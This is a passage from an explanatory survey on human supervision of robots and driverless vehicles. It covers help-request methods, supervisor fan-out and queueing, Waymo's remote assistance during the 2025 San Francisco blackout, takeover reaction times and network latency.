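The team trained this network in two ways. One version learned from a person's labels of whether the robot's action at each step was helping the task along. The other learned only from whether each whole run had succeeded, which takes much less work to record. The data for familiar conditions in the table come from 160 runs of a real arm in a toy kitchen. For the changed conditions, the team moved objects and added new ones, then recorded another 469 runs. The conformal thresholds in the table use the spread of the probabilities as their score.

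| Method | Familiar: needed requests it made | Familiar: requests that were needed | Changed: needed requests it made |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, labels for each step | 78% | 80% | 43% |
| INSIGHT, labels for each run | 19% | 85% | 10% |
| Conformal threshold, labels for each step | 82% | 32% | 75% |
| Conformal threshold, labels for each run | 76% | 32% | 10% |

The conformal thresholds aimed to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. In familiar conditions, the threshold calibrated on step labels did so, but two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary. The guarantee limits missed requests but not false alarms. INSIGHT with step labels had far fewer false alarms, but in changed conditions it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. The team acknowledges that the step labels are also partly subjective.

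Requests also differ in how much they demand of a person. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a system that chooses between asking a quick question and asking someone to guide the arm by hand. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model judges which results match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option, and conformal prediction narrows the options to a shortlist. If only one movement remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks for a physical correction, which later serves as training data.

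The judging model tended to be overconfident. Suppose a user asks for a block to go in "my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favors the right-hand hole and doesn't account for the user possibly being left-handed. The team got better results by having the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning. Telling it to reason step by step led the robot to ask for help in nearly every case.

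After calibration on 80 cases, the shortlists met their 85% target on 40 test cases. In a task of moving a cup to a bin, people had to intervene at 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will. An older method, in which the robot asks when several copies of its policy disagree, needed intervention at 16% of steps. Clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, but that is only three of the 20 such trials per task. The system also relies on accurate predictions, because the robot may not ask a question if it wrongly predicts that a movement will succeed.

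### Calibrating on whole tasks

An owner usually wants to control how often the whole task fails. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrated their robot to control this rate directly in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The robot consults a memory of expert demonstrations as it works. A small network predicts how far the robot's next movement will be from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the predicted distance exceeds a threshold.

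To choose the threshold, the team runs complete tasks at many candidate settings and counts the failures. Each setting needs its own runs because every request for help changes what happens next. A setting passes only if its failure count would be surprisingly low for a robot that failed at the highest rate the owner allows. Suppose the owner allows 20% failures and the team runs 100 tasks per setting. A robot with a true failure rate of 20% would fail 13 times or fewer only about 4.7% of the time, so 13 failures would pass a 5% test if the team tried only one setting. If the team tries ten settings, each has to pass a 0.5% test to keep the overall risk of a false pass at 5%, and the limit drops to nine failures. The team then picks the passing setting with the fewest requests.

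Liu and colleagues tested three robot models on four sets of simulated tasks and met the success target in 11 of the 12 combinations. The other combination reached 78.9%, just short of its 80% target. With one model, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0% when the robot asked for help at 49% of its decision points. Asking equally often at random moments raised it only to 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right moments.

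These results may not carry over to human supervisors. The "expert" was another trained policy, which answered immediately and without fatigue. A person who had to supply the movement at half of all decision points would be close to teleoperating the robot. On the longest tasks, the same model requested help at 66% of decision points and still succeeded only 42.7% of the time, which met the 40% target.

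The system also stores each correction, which changes the robot's behavior. The guarantee then no longer holds for the old threshold, so the team recalibrates with fresh runs after every update. This is easy in simulation, but a company with real robots would have to repeat a large set of test runs each time.

### Learning when help is useful

Uncertainty alone isn't enough to decide when a robot should ask for help, because the robot may be badly stuck in a place where the supervisor can't help either. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used past interventions to train an alert system to predict how much progress a robot would make alone and how much new ground it would cover after help. Their data came from 134 simulated runs in which a robot explored tunnels and people could set waypoints to guide it. Training rewarded alerts that led to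 progress and penalized those that did not.

Twenty people then supervised a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in three ten-minute sessions. One session had no alerts. In another, fixed rules triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or covered no new ground for 10 seconds. The third used the learned system. In all three sessions, participants also had to check the robot's labels for objects it had detected.

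| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (higher is harder) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts beat the fixed rules on all four measures. Recovery after an alert was also faster, averaging 11 seconds instead of 14, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants found the session without alerts the hardest, since they had to keep checking on the robot while doing their other work. Their trust in the robot did not differ reliably between sessions.

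The team used simulated supervisors to vary the quality of help. With fixed rules, the robot took 101 seconds to recover with novice-style help and 71 seconds with expert-style help. With learned alerts, those times fell to 41 and 29 seconds. The team also replayed 40 situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored an average of 7.7 m² more ground with help, so it would not simply have recovered by itself.

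Most people in the study were novices, and the system measured success by ground covered, without accounting for harm. An exploring robot can reasonably keep trying without asking when help is unlikely to be useful. But a robotaxi that can't tell whether a road is clear should stop even if nobody available can help, so its designers can't treat a decision not to ask as permission to proceed.

### Silent errors, late requests and approval by habit

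A robot that is confident but wrong doesn't ask for help, so these errors are the hardest to fix by adjusting the confidence threshold. A partial defense is to monitor for unusual situations instead of low confidence. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) compared a robot model's internal state with states recorded during successful runs and paused the robot when they differed too much. A real arm working near the edge of its reach triggered a protective stop in all 20 trials without the monitor and in 4 of 20 with it. Lyu and colleagues note that the monitor may miss failures that resemble normal operation. For example, an arm that smoothly picks up the salt instead of the sugar might look normal throughout.

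Systems that wait for strong evidence ask for help late. In failed runs, Karli and colleagues' network trained on step labels first asked at step 5.6 on average. Their network trained on run outcomes first asked at step 7.9 on average, sometimes after the robot had already stalled. A stalled arm in a toy kitchen can wait for an answer, but a moving vehicle may have only seconds, and a supervisor who was looking elsewhere will use up some of that time.

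The earlier system also asked more often. It made 0.7 requests per successful run and 7.1 per failed run, compared with 0.1 and 1.6 for the later system. But *PACT* (2026), on robots that assist people with a series of tasks, found that methods that rarely asked could do worse when it was still unclear what the person wanted.

If a robot asks for help too often, the answers can get worse. The best evidence comes from people who supervise AI software agents, where approvals are frequent and easy to count. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. The paper argues that such a large drop points to habit, though the reviewers may also have had good reason to trust the agents more. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing their agents' work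 because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

Experienced users still pay some attention, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval fatigue as a core weakness of human oversight, but it also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users both approve more actions automatically and interrupt their AI agents more often. There is less evidence on robots, and the ten-minute sessions in Jiang and colleagues' study were probably too short for habits to form.

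The cost comparison depends on the error rate after review, which rises if supervisors approve proposals out of habit. A supervisor who approves every proposal has the same error rate as the robot, so the delivery robot's request would save nothing and still cost 10. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how many errors reviewers catch by planting incorrect proposals among the real ones and blocking them from taking effect. If the delivery robot's supervisors let 80% of its wrong proposals through and never rejected a correct one, the error rate after review would be 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, the point at which asking stops being worthwhile.

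## Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

When a robot only occasionally requests help, its supervisor has free time between requests, which companies would like to use for handling requests from other robots. The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how long each robot can run alone, how long each request takes to handle, and whether the requests come at different times.

### Fan-out

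The number of robots that one person can handle at once is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed the measure in 2003. It combines two times:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) defines neglect time as how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time as how long the person needs to deal with the robot.

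If a delivery robot runs for 10 minutes between requests and each request takes 1 minute, the fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11. While the first robot runs alone, the supervisor can help ten others and return just as the first needs help again.

That only works if the robots ask strictly in turn. If the running and answering times vary randomly around the same averages, several robots will sometimes ask at once, and at other times none will. A standard queueing calculation with exponentially distributed times gives an average wait of about 2.1 minutes per request, even though the supervisor is idle 16% of the time. Each robot works 76% of the time instead of 91%.

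Switching between robots lowers the number further. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to work out where the next robot is and what it is facing, each request takes 1.5 minutes and the fan-out drops to 7.7, or seven robots in practice. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the formula assumes ideal, sequential switching and leaves out false alarms. It therefore gives an upper bound. If false alarms doubled the number of requests in the original example, each robot would send one every 5 minutes and the fan-out would be 6.

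In experiments, the number of robots one person can supervise tends to be modest. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that when Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had people send simulated robots on a search, the benefit of adding robots leveled off at about eight. They expected the number to depend heavily on the task. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots in parallel as they moved objects in cluttered scenes. Twenty scenes took at most 25 minutes of the person's time, compared with up to 100 minutes when the scenes were handled one at a time. But the robots spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the person, planning took slightly longer, and fewer attempts succeeded.

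A better interface can raise fan-out as much as a better robot can. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats a supervisor's free time as dependent on both. In the delivery example, halving the interaction time to 30 seconds gives a fan-out of 21, and so does doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes. But the formula does not penalize wrong answers, so a company that aimed only for high fan-out could achieve it by hurrying its supervisors.

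### When requests queue

Large fleets usually send their requests for help to a pool of supervisors. Suppose 1,000 robots each send one request an hour, and each request takes a supervisor 30 seconds. That makes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps 30,000 / 3,600 ≈ 8.3 people busy on average.

Nine people could barely keep up with the requests, and the robots would wait an average of 34 seconds. With 12 people on duty, about 18% of requests have to wait, and the average wait is under 2 seconds. These figures come from the Erlang C formula, which call centers use to decide how many staff they need. The waits are short because three or four of the 12 people are idle at any moment.

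If requests rise fivefold, 5,000 arrive each hour. Twelve people can answer 12 × 120 = 1,440 an hour, so at first the backlog grows by about 59 requests a minute. Growth then slows because a waiting robot makes no new requests. The backlog levels off when only 288 of the 1,000 robots are moving, since 288 robots making five requests an hour produce 1,440. The other 712 are standing still, and the average wait is 29 minutes.

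One such hour barely raises the daily average. Over a day with 23 normal hours and one bad one, the fleet needs 9.7 people on average, still comfortably below 12.

The Erlang C formula assumes that requests arrive independently, as calls to a call center mostly do. But robots that run the same software in the same city can all meet the same problem at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) discusses a queueing-theory estimate that the United States would need 19,072 remote drivers if every vehicle drove itself. If all the vehicles in the paper's emergency scenario needed help at once, those drivers would face 147,000 requests, or nearly eight each.

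Researchers who report low average loads sometimes caution that these averages do not rule out simultaneous alerts or long waits. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) includes this caution with its estimate, based on measurements of a single arm, that ten robot arms learning to handle a test tube would occupy one shared operator 30.8% of the time.

Supervisors may also have to do more than answer requests. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots that needed staff to load them, receive their deliveries, clean them and sometimes rescue them. Demand for staff support rose from about 29 minutes with one robot to 96–100 minutes with four, on a normalized daily scale. Once the simulation scheduled this support, every robot fleet it tested delivered late more often than human porters alone. In another simulation, *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026),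 the robots' disadvantage more than doubled when the hospital cut its porters to 44, because the robots needed help from the same people, who had less time to give it when they were busy.

### Choosing which robot gets help first

First come, first served is the simplest rule for choosing which waiting robot to help next, but it ignores whether a robot is idling in a storeroom or blocking a fire exit. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a family of methods for ranking robots in a fleet that is still learning. The robots share one control policy, and a person's actions while steering any of them become training data for that policy.

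At every time step, the software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that has no help yet. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free. A supervisor who starts steering a robot has to stay with it for a minimum number of steps, which prevents supervisors from switching too quickly between robots.

The team's own ranking, called C.U.R. for "constraint, uncertainty, risk", puts robots that are stuck and need a physical reset first, then robots that are unsure what to do, then robots that are likely to get stuck soon. For an initial period, however, C.U.R. leaves stuck robots where they are, because a badly trained robot would probably get stuck again. People's time is better spent steering other robots, because that produces training data.

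To compare rankings, the team defined return on human effort:

return = (supervisors / robots) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and human time was measured in hundreds of time steps. Suppose two people supervise four robots that complete 60 tasks, using 29 units of human time. The return is (2/4) × 60/(1 + 29) = 1. If the robots complete the same 60 tasks under another ranking with only 14 units, the return is 2.

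Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots with 10 supervisors on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robotic hand manipulating a cube. C.U.R. completed more tasks than the alternatives in all three, and its return was up to 8.8 times as high. But trained programs stood in for the human supervisors. With the hand, C.U.R. also caused more resets, probably because each reset gave a poorly trained robot another chance to drop the cube.

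The team then had two people supervise four real robot arms, which pushed small cubes toward targets. C.U.R. still did best, but only by a small margin. One reason may be that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. The robot then learns to be unsure which to choose, so it gets priority for human help even though either push would work.

Return on human effort suits warehouses better than public roads because it counts completed tasks, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance scores no worse than one that delays a single passenger. It would also be hard to defend leaving stuck robots idle on a public road to get better training data. Hoque and colleagues note that designers of safety-critical systems could choose a different objective, such as minimizing failures.

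Their model assumes that all supervisors are equally good, understand every situation perfectly, switch between robots instantly and work over a network without delay. *IIFL* (2023) allows supervisors to differ from each other, but it keeps the robots' time steps synchronized.

Switching between robots can greatly reduce the number of requests supervisors can handle. If the 12 supervisors in the queue example need 30 seconds to get their bearings before each 30-second answer, their capacity falls from 1,440 to 720 requests an hour, too few for even a normal hour with 1,000 requests. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operation at road works, lists the time and effort of switching among the problems researchers have raised, along with how many extra operators a fleet needs while one vehicle is in a takeover. Dividing the work is a partial solution. In *Control Center Framework for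 Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a fleet manager watches many vehicles for abnormalities, and each remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time.

*FleetAgent* (2026) aims to identify which vehicles probably need an operator, using compact network messages that also give the operator a quick picture of the situation. Delay sets a harder limit on what supervisors can do for humanoid robots. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out that a humanoid can fall over if a control update arrives late, while a wheeled robot might just stop. The humanoid therefore has to keep its own balance, although planning can wait for a distant server or a busy supervisor.

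### What companies disclose about staffing

According to Waymo, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half of the agents were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines.

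The ratio limits how much help the cars could get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week, so agents could spend less than two minutes on an average ride even if they were never idle. If each answer took 30 seconds, they could handle at most 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per vehicle. The actual time per ride and number of requests could be far lower.

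All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff intervene, his office reported. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can tell whether one agent per 43 vehicles means that the cars need little help or that the agents are very busy. Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles at a March 2 hearing in San Francisco, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. However, Waymo had published its worldwide totals for both two weeks earlier.

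Some companies publish a figure for autonomy, but it may not measure how often people help. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) describes a fleet of more than 20 delivery robots in Seoul. Despite the title, the figure is a share of the distance traveled, not of journeys. It comes from a December 2 statement by the robots' operator, Woowa Brothers, not from a study. *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) also attributes it to the company.

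The share of distance that robots cover on their own could be much higher than the share of trips they complete without help. If every 2 km trip included 16 m with human intervention, the robots would cover 99.2% of the distance on their own but complete no trip unaided. Depending on how the company counts, the distance figure may not change when an operator approves a crossing while the robot waits at the curb.

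Woowa Brothers reports that one operator now oversees more than 20 delivery robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025, and that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. The company credits a change in its monitoring system, which used to make operators watch every robot continuously and now gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. But it did not report the number of interventions, so readers can't calculate an operator's workload. And if a blackout stopped all the robots at once, their one operator would have to help them one by one.

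### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can proceed, then wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

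The timeline below combines two filings with California's utilities regulator. One is from Waymo (2026), which had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
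| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew arrives at the substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests start to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
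| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is fully blocking Grant Avenue and a fire crew |
| 5:53 p.m. | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about self-driving cars |

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. The city had faced a similar but smaller problem on June 8, 2025, when five calls to the hotline brought no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

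The city counted 42 incidents with self-driving cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The true numbers are probably higher, because city staff put emergencies ahead of record-keeping.

Waymo at first treated its figures as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a conference with the regulator on January 9, the company's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. (SFCTA seems to have confused stops with cars when it reported "over 1500" stalled robotaxis.) In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the other 60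 or so. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Waymo blames the delays on the surge in requests. That can't explain the car at the substation, which was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before requests surged. Waymo's explanation is also hard to check for the rest of the evening, because the company has not disclosed the number of requests, the response times or how many cars were stuck at intersections waiting for an answer. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), which represents competing drivers, objected to this lack of disclosure.

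The total amount of work was probably not the main problem. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, that would have been about 58 hours of work. Seventy agents, the number on duty two months later, could have finished it in 50 minutes, a light load if spread over an afternoon. Either many requests came at once, or they took much longer than 30 seconds, or too few of them reached a free agent.

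Before Waymo had given its explanation, law scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting, queuing and assigning requests could cause spiraling delays, worse than a shortage of agents alone would. Pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are lined up at a dark signal, answering the third car's request doesn't help until the first two have moved. The stopped cars also hold up traffic, which can cause more cars to stop and request help. A system that handles every request separately doesn't account for which cars are blocking others or how one delay leads to more requests.

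Philip Koopman also looked beyond the cars' software, telling Fortune (2025) that the disruption appeared to be an "operational management failure". The cars stopped and requested confirmation when unsure, as their designers intended. Waymo had adopted these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and it kept them as the fleet grew. A check takes a few seconds on a normal day, but when hundreds of cars request one together, the backlog can delay an ambulance by 40 minutes.

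At the hearing in March, Waymo apologized. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard", said its representative Sam Cooper, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context, so they send fewer requests. It has added training for hotline dispatchers and a system for deciding which problems to deal with first. It would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

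Reducing requests is much cheaper than hiring for the worst hour. The fleet in the queue example would need at least 42 people on duty to handle its fivefold surge, and more than 30 of them would usually have nothing to do. But with fewer requests, the cars cross more dark intersections without human confirmation. The taxi drivers' filing cites onlookers who saw Waymo cars drive through dark intersections without stopping that day. Those reports are secondhand, but they describe the kind of error that a confirmation check is meant to catch.

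Marking a region also works only for a problem that Waymo can recognize and describe to its cars in advance. An earthquake could damage roads, knock out traffic lights and cut the mobile network at once. Adding agents wouldn't help if the cars' requests couldn't reach them, and the cars would have to get out of the way of ambulances by themselves.

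## What a supervisor can notice and do in time

Even a supervisor who is free the moment something goes wrong can respond too late, because the robot keeps moving while the person works out what to do.

### A time budget in meters

Suppose a driverless shuttle is traveling at 10 m/s (about 22 mph) while a remote supervisor watches its live video, ready to press a stop button. If something appears in its path, the shuttle travels another meter for every tenth of a second that passes before it starts braking.

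| Step | Time | Distance traveled |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the supervisor | 0.15 s | 1.5 m |
| Supervisor notices the object | 0.7 s | 7 m |
| Supervisor understands what it is | 1.0 s | 10 m |
| Supervisor decides to stop | 0.5 s | 5 m |
| Supervisor presses the button | 0.5 s | 5 m |
| Command reaches the shuttle | 0.15 s | 1.5 m |
| Shuttle brakes to a stop | 2.0 s | 10 m |
| Total | 5.0 s | 40 m |

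The network delays are based on Waymo's figure for its US centers, on the assumption that commands take as long to arrive as video. The shuttle brakes hard, at 5 m/s². The supervisor's four steps add up to 2.7 seconds, about the average in experiments on drivers taking over from automation, but the split between the steps is only illustrative.

The shuttle travels 30 m before its brakes respond, and the supervisor accounts for 27 m of that. Eliminating network delay would save 3 m, but the shuttle would travel another 10 m if the supervisor were looking at another screen for one second.

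If a child runs out 15 m ahead, the shuttle reaches the child in 1.5 seconds, while the supervisor is still making sense of the picture. Automatic brakes that respond in 0.2 seconds would stop the shuttle in 12 m. The supervisor is better suited to handling a tree lying across the road 80 m ahead, which leaves 4 seconds to spare, or a road closure 300 m ahead, which leaves 26 seconds.

Higher speeds increase both the distance covered during the delay and the braking distance. At 30 m/s (67 mph), the same delays account for 90 m and braking for another 90 m.

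*End-to-End Teleoperated Driving Video Transmission Under 6G with AI and Blockchain* gives a general formula for the time before a remote driver's reaction takes effect:

L = T_v + T_RTT + T_rx

Here T_v is the video processing time, T_RTT is the network round-trip time, and T_rx is the reaction time of the human and the vehicle. The researchers measured the first two terms but left out the third, which is by far the largest in the shuttle example.

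### Taking the wheel and regaining control

The best data on human reaction times come from drivers sitting in the car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the hazard itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, it averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

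Each of those 520 values is a group average, so individual drivers could be much slower. Martens and Zhang (2020), who co-wrote the meta-analysis, pointed out in their talk *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from the outliers. A company that planned for 2.72 seconds would be planning for an average driver in an average experiment. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used real cars.

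Drivers seem to take over more slowly when they have more time. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it probably reflects how long they chose to wait more than how fast they could react.

A driver can take over quickly but badly. Researchers can time when a driver's hands reach the wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel without knowing what is in the next lane. Takeover time usually ends a little later, at a point that *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines as the driver's first conscious input. It can therefore be short even if the driver swerves into a truck.

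Good control depends on situation awareness: perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* cites studies in which drivers needed 3 to 20 seconds to regain it after a takeover request. The shuttle would travel 30 to 200 m in that time. Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier reviews. According to one, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds is adequate.

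Remote drivers may need longer still, since they can't feel the vehicle move and may have been looking at a different street a moment earlier. Reisinger, Wilbrink and colleagues (2026) called the problem "largely unexplored" in *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, which reports an experiment on it with 47 people. This lack of evidence matters because some companies propose having one remote operator supervise more than 30 vehicles. In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) criticize the assumption behind such plans that remote staff can easily replace safety drivers in the vehicle.

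### Why people are bad at waiting for a failure

After hours of nothing happening, the shuttle's supervisor has to act within seconds. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this is a poor way to use people. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then rely on people to watch the automation and do whatever the designers couldn't automate. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies at least as well to a robotaxi.

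The first problem Bainbridge raised was vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. She cited experiments going back to 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. She concluded that automatic alarms have to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy down readings without taking them in.

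Even well-rested people can become complacent, because they check a machine less if it has rarely been wrong. Suppose a delivery robot makes a dangerous mistake at one crossing in 10,000. A supervisor who watches 400 crossings a day would see one such mistake about every 25 working days, and every check in between would prove unnecessary. Attention can easily drift in these conditions, as it did before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, when the safety driver of an Uber test car was looking away from the road.

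Supervisors can also be alert without looking in the right places. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* found that onboard operators were generally alert enough. But they failed to look left in 21% of the situations that called for it, right in 38%, and to the rear in 58%.

Someone who has been controlling a process also has a mental picture of its current state and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build up this picture. A supervisor who gets a sudden alarm has to act without that picture.

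Skills also fade without practice. A practiced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, a practiced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and takeovers tend to happen when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Remote driving could have the same problem if future operators have spent most of their lives as passengers.

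Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested how much people monitoring vehicles remotely rely on the vehicles' messages about their situation. Their 24 participants each watched videos from three, five, seven or nine simulated vehicles for 15 minutes at a time and decided which ones needed help. A text message gave each vehicle's reason for stopping and, where necessary, requested assistance. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help, and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't.

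Following the messages works well as long as they are right. Most of the stops without a request needed no help, so the 94% figure mostly reflects correct choices. But supervisors who follow the messages this closely may add little protection when a vehicle misjudges its own situation.

The participants were also impatient. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more often they intervened, whether or not it needed help. More than half of their unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which participants couldn't follow from the forward camera.

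Fifteen-minute sessions can't show what months of this work do to people. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, but they still had doubts about whether their feedback had an effect. They were reading logs without time pressure, so a person watching a shuttle may experience the work differently.

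### The delays that companies report

In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long information takes to travel between their vehicles and remote staff. The table also shows how far a vehicle would move in that time at 10 m/s.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case, where reported | Distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – | 1.5 m |
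| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | – | 2.5 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 1–1.4 m, at worst 5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | 2 m |
| Motional, vehicle to staff | 300 ms | – | 3 m |
| Motional, staff to vehicle | 80 ms | – | 0.8 m |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | at worst 3.3 m |
| Aurora | none given | none given | – |
| Tesla | none given | none given | – |

Tesla's missing figure matters most because its staff can drive the cars directly at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car would travel 1.3 m during a 300 ms delay.

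Markey's office cites a 2019 experiment by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The companies' one-way figures understate the delay a remote driver faces, because the driver sees the result of a steering movement only after the command has reached the car and the new picture has come back. Motional's two delays add up to 380 ms. If Waymo's commands take as long as its video, the total would be 300 ms for US staff and 500 ms for overseas staff.

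Cameras, video compression and screens also add delay, and Markey's report does not specify whether the companies counted this delay. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports 413 ms between a steering movement and its effect on the screen in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich, before any network delay was added.

No US standard sets a limit. The Transportation Research Board's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving* lists latency, operator response time, staffing and training among the areas without minimum requirements.

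### Driving with a delay

Delay makes steering harder because the remote driver corrects errors that are already out of date. If the car drifts left and the video is half a second behind, the driver steers right, sees no change and may steer further right. By the time the video shows the first correction, the car has gone too far. At delays above about 200 ms, remote drivers tend to make a small movement, wait for the result and then make another. This is reasonable for creeping around a parked truck but won't work in moving traffic.

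Neumeier and colleagues compared delays of 0, 150 and 300 ms. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' summary, 150 ms did no significant harm. A delay of 300 ms clearly worsened driving in difficult tasks, such as a course marked by pylons, but was often tolerable in simple or slow ones.

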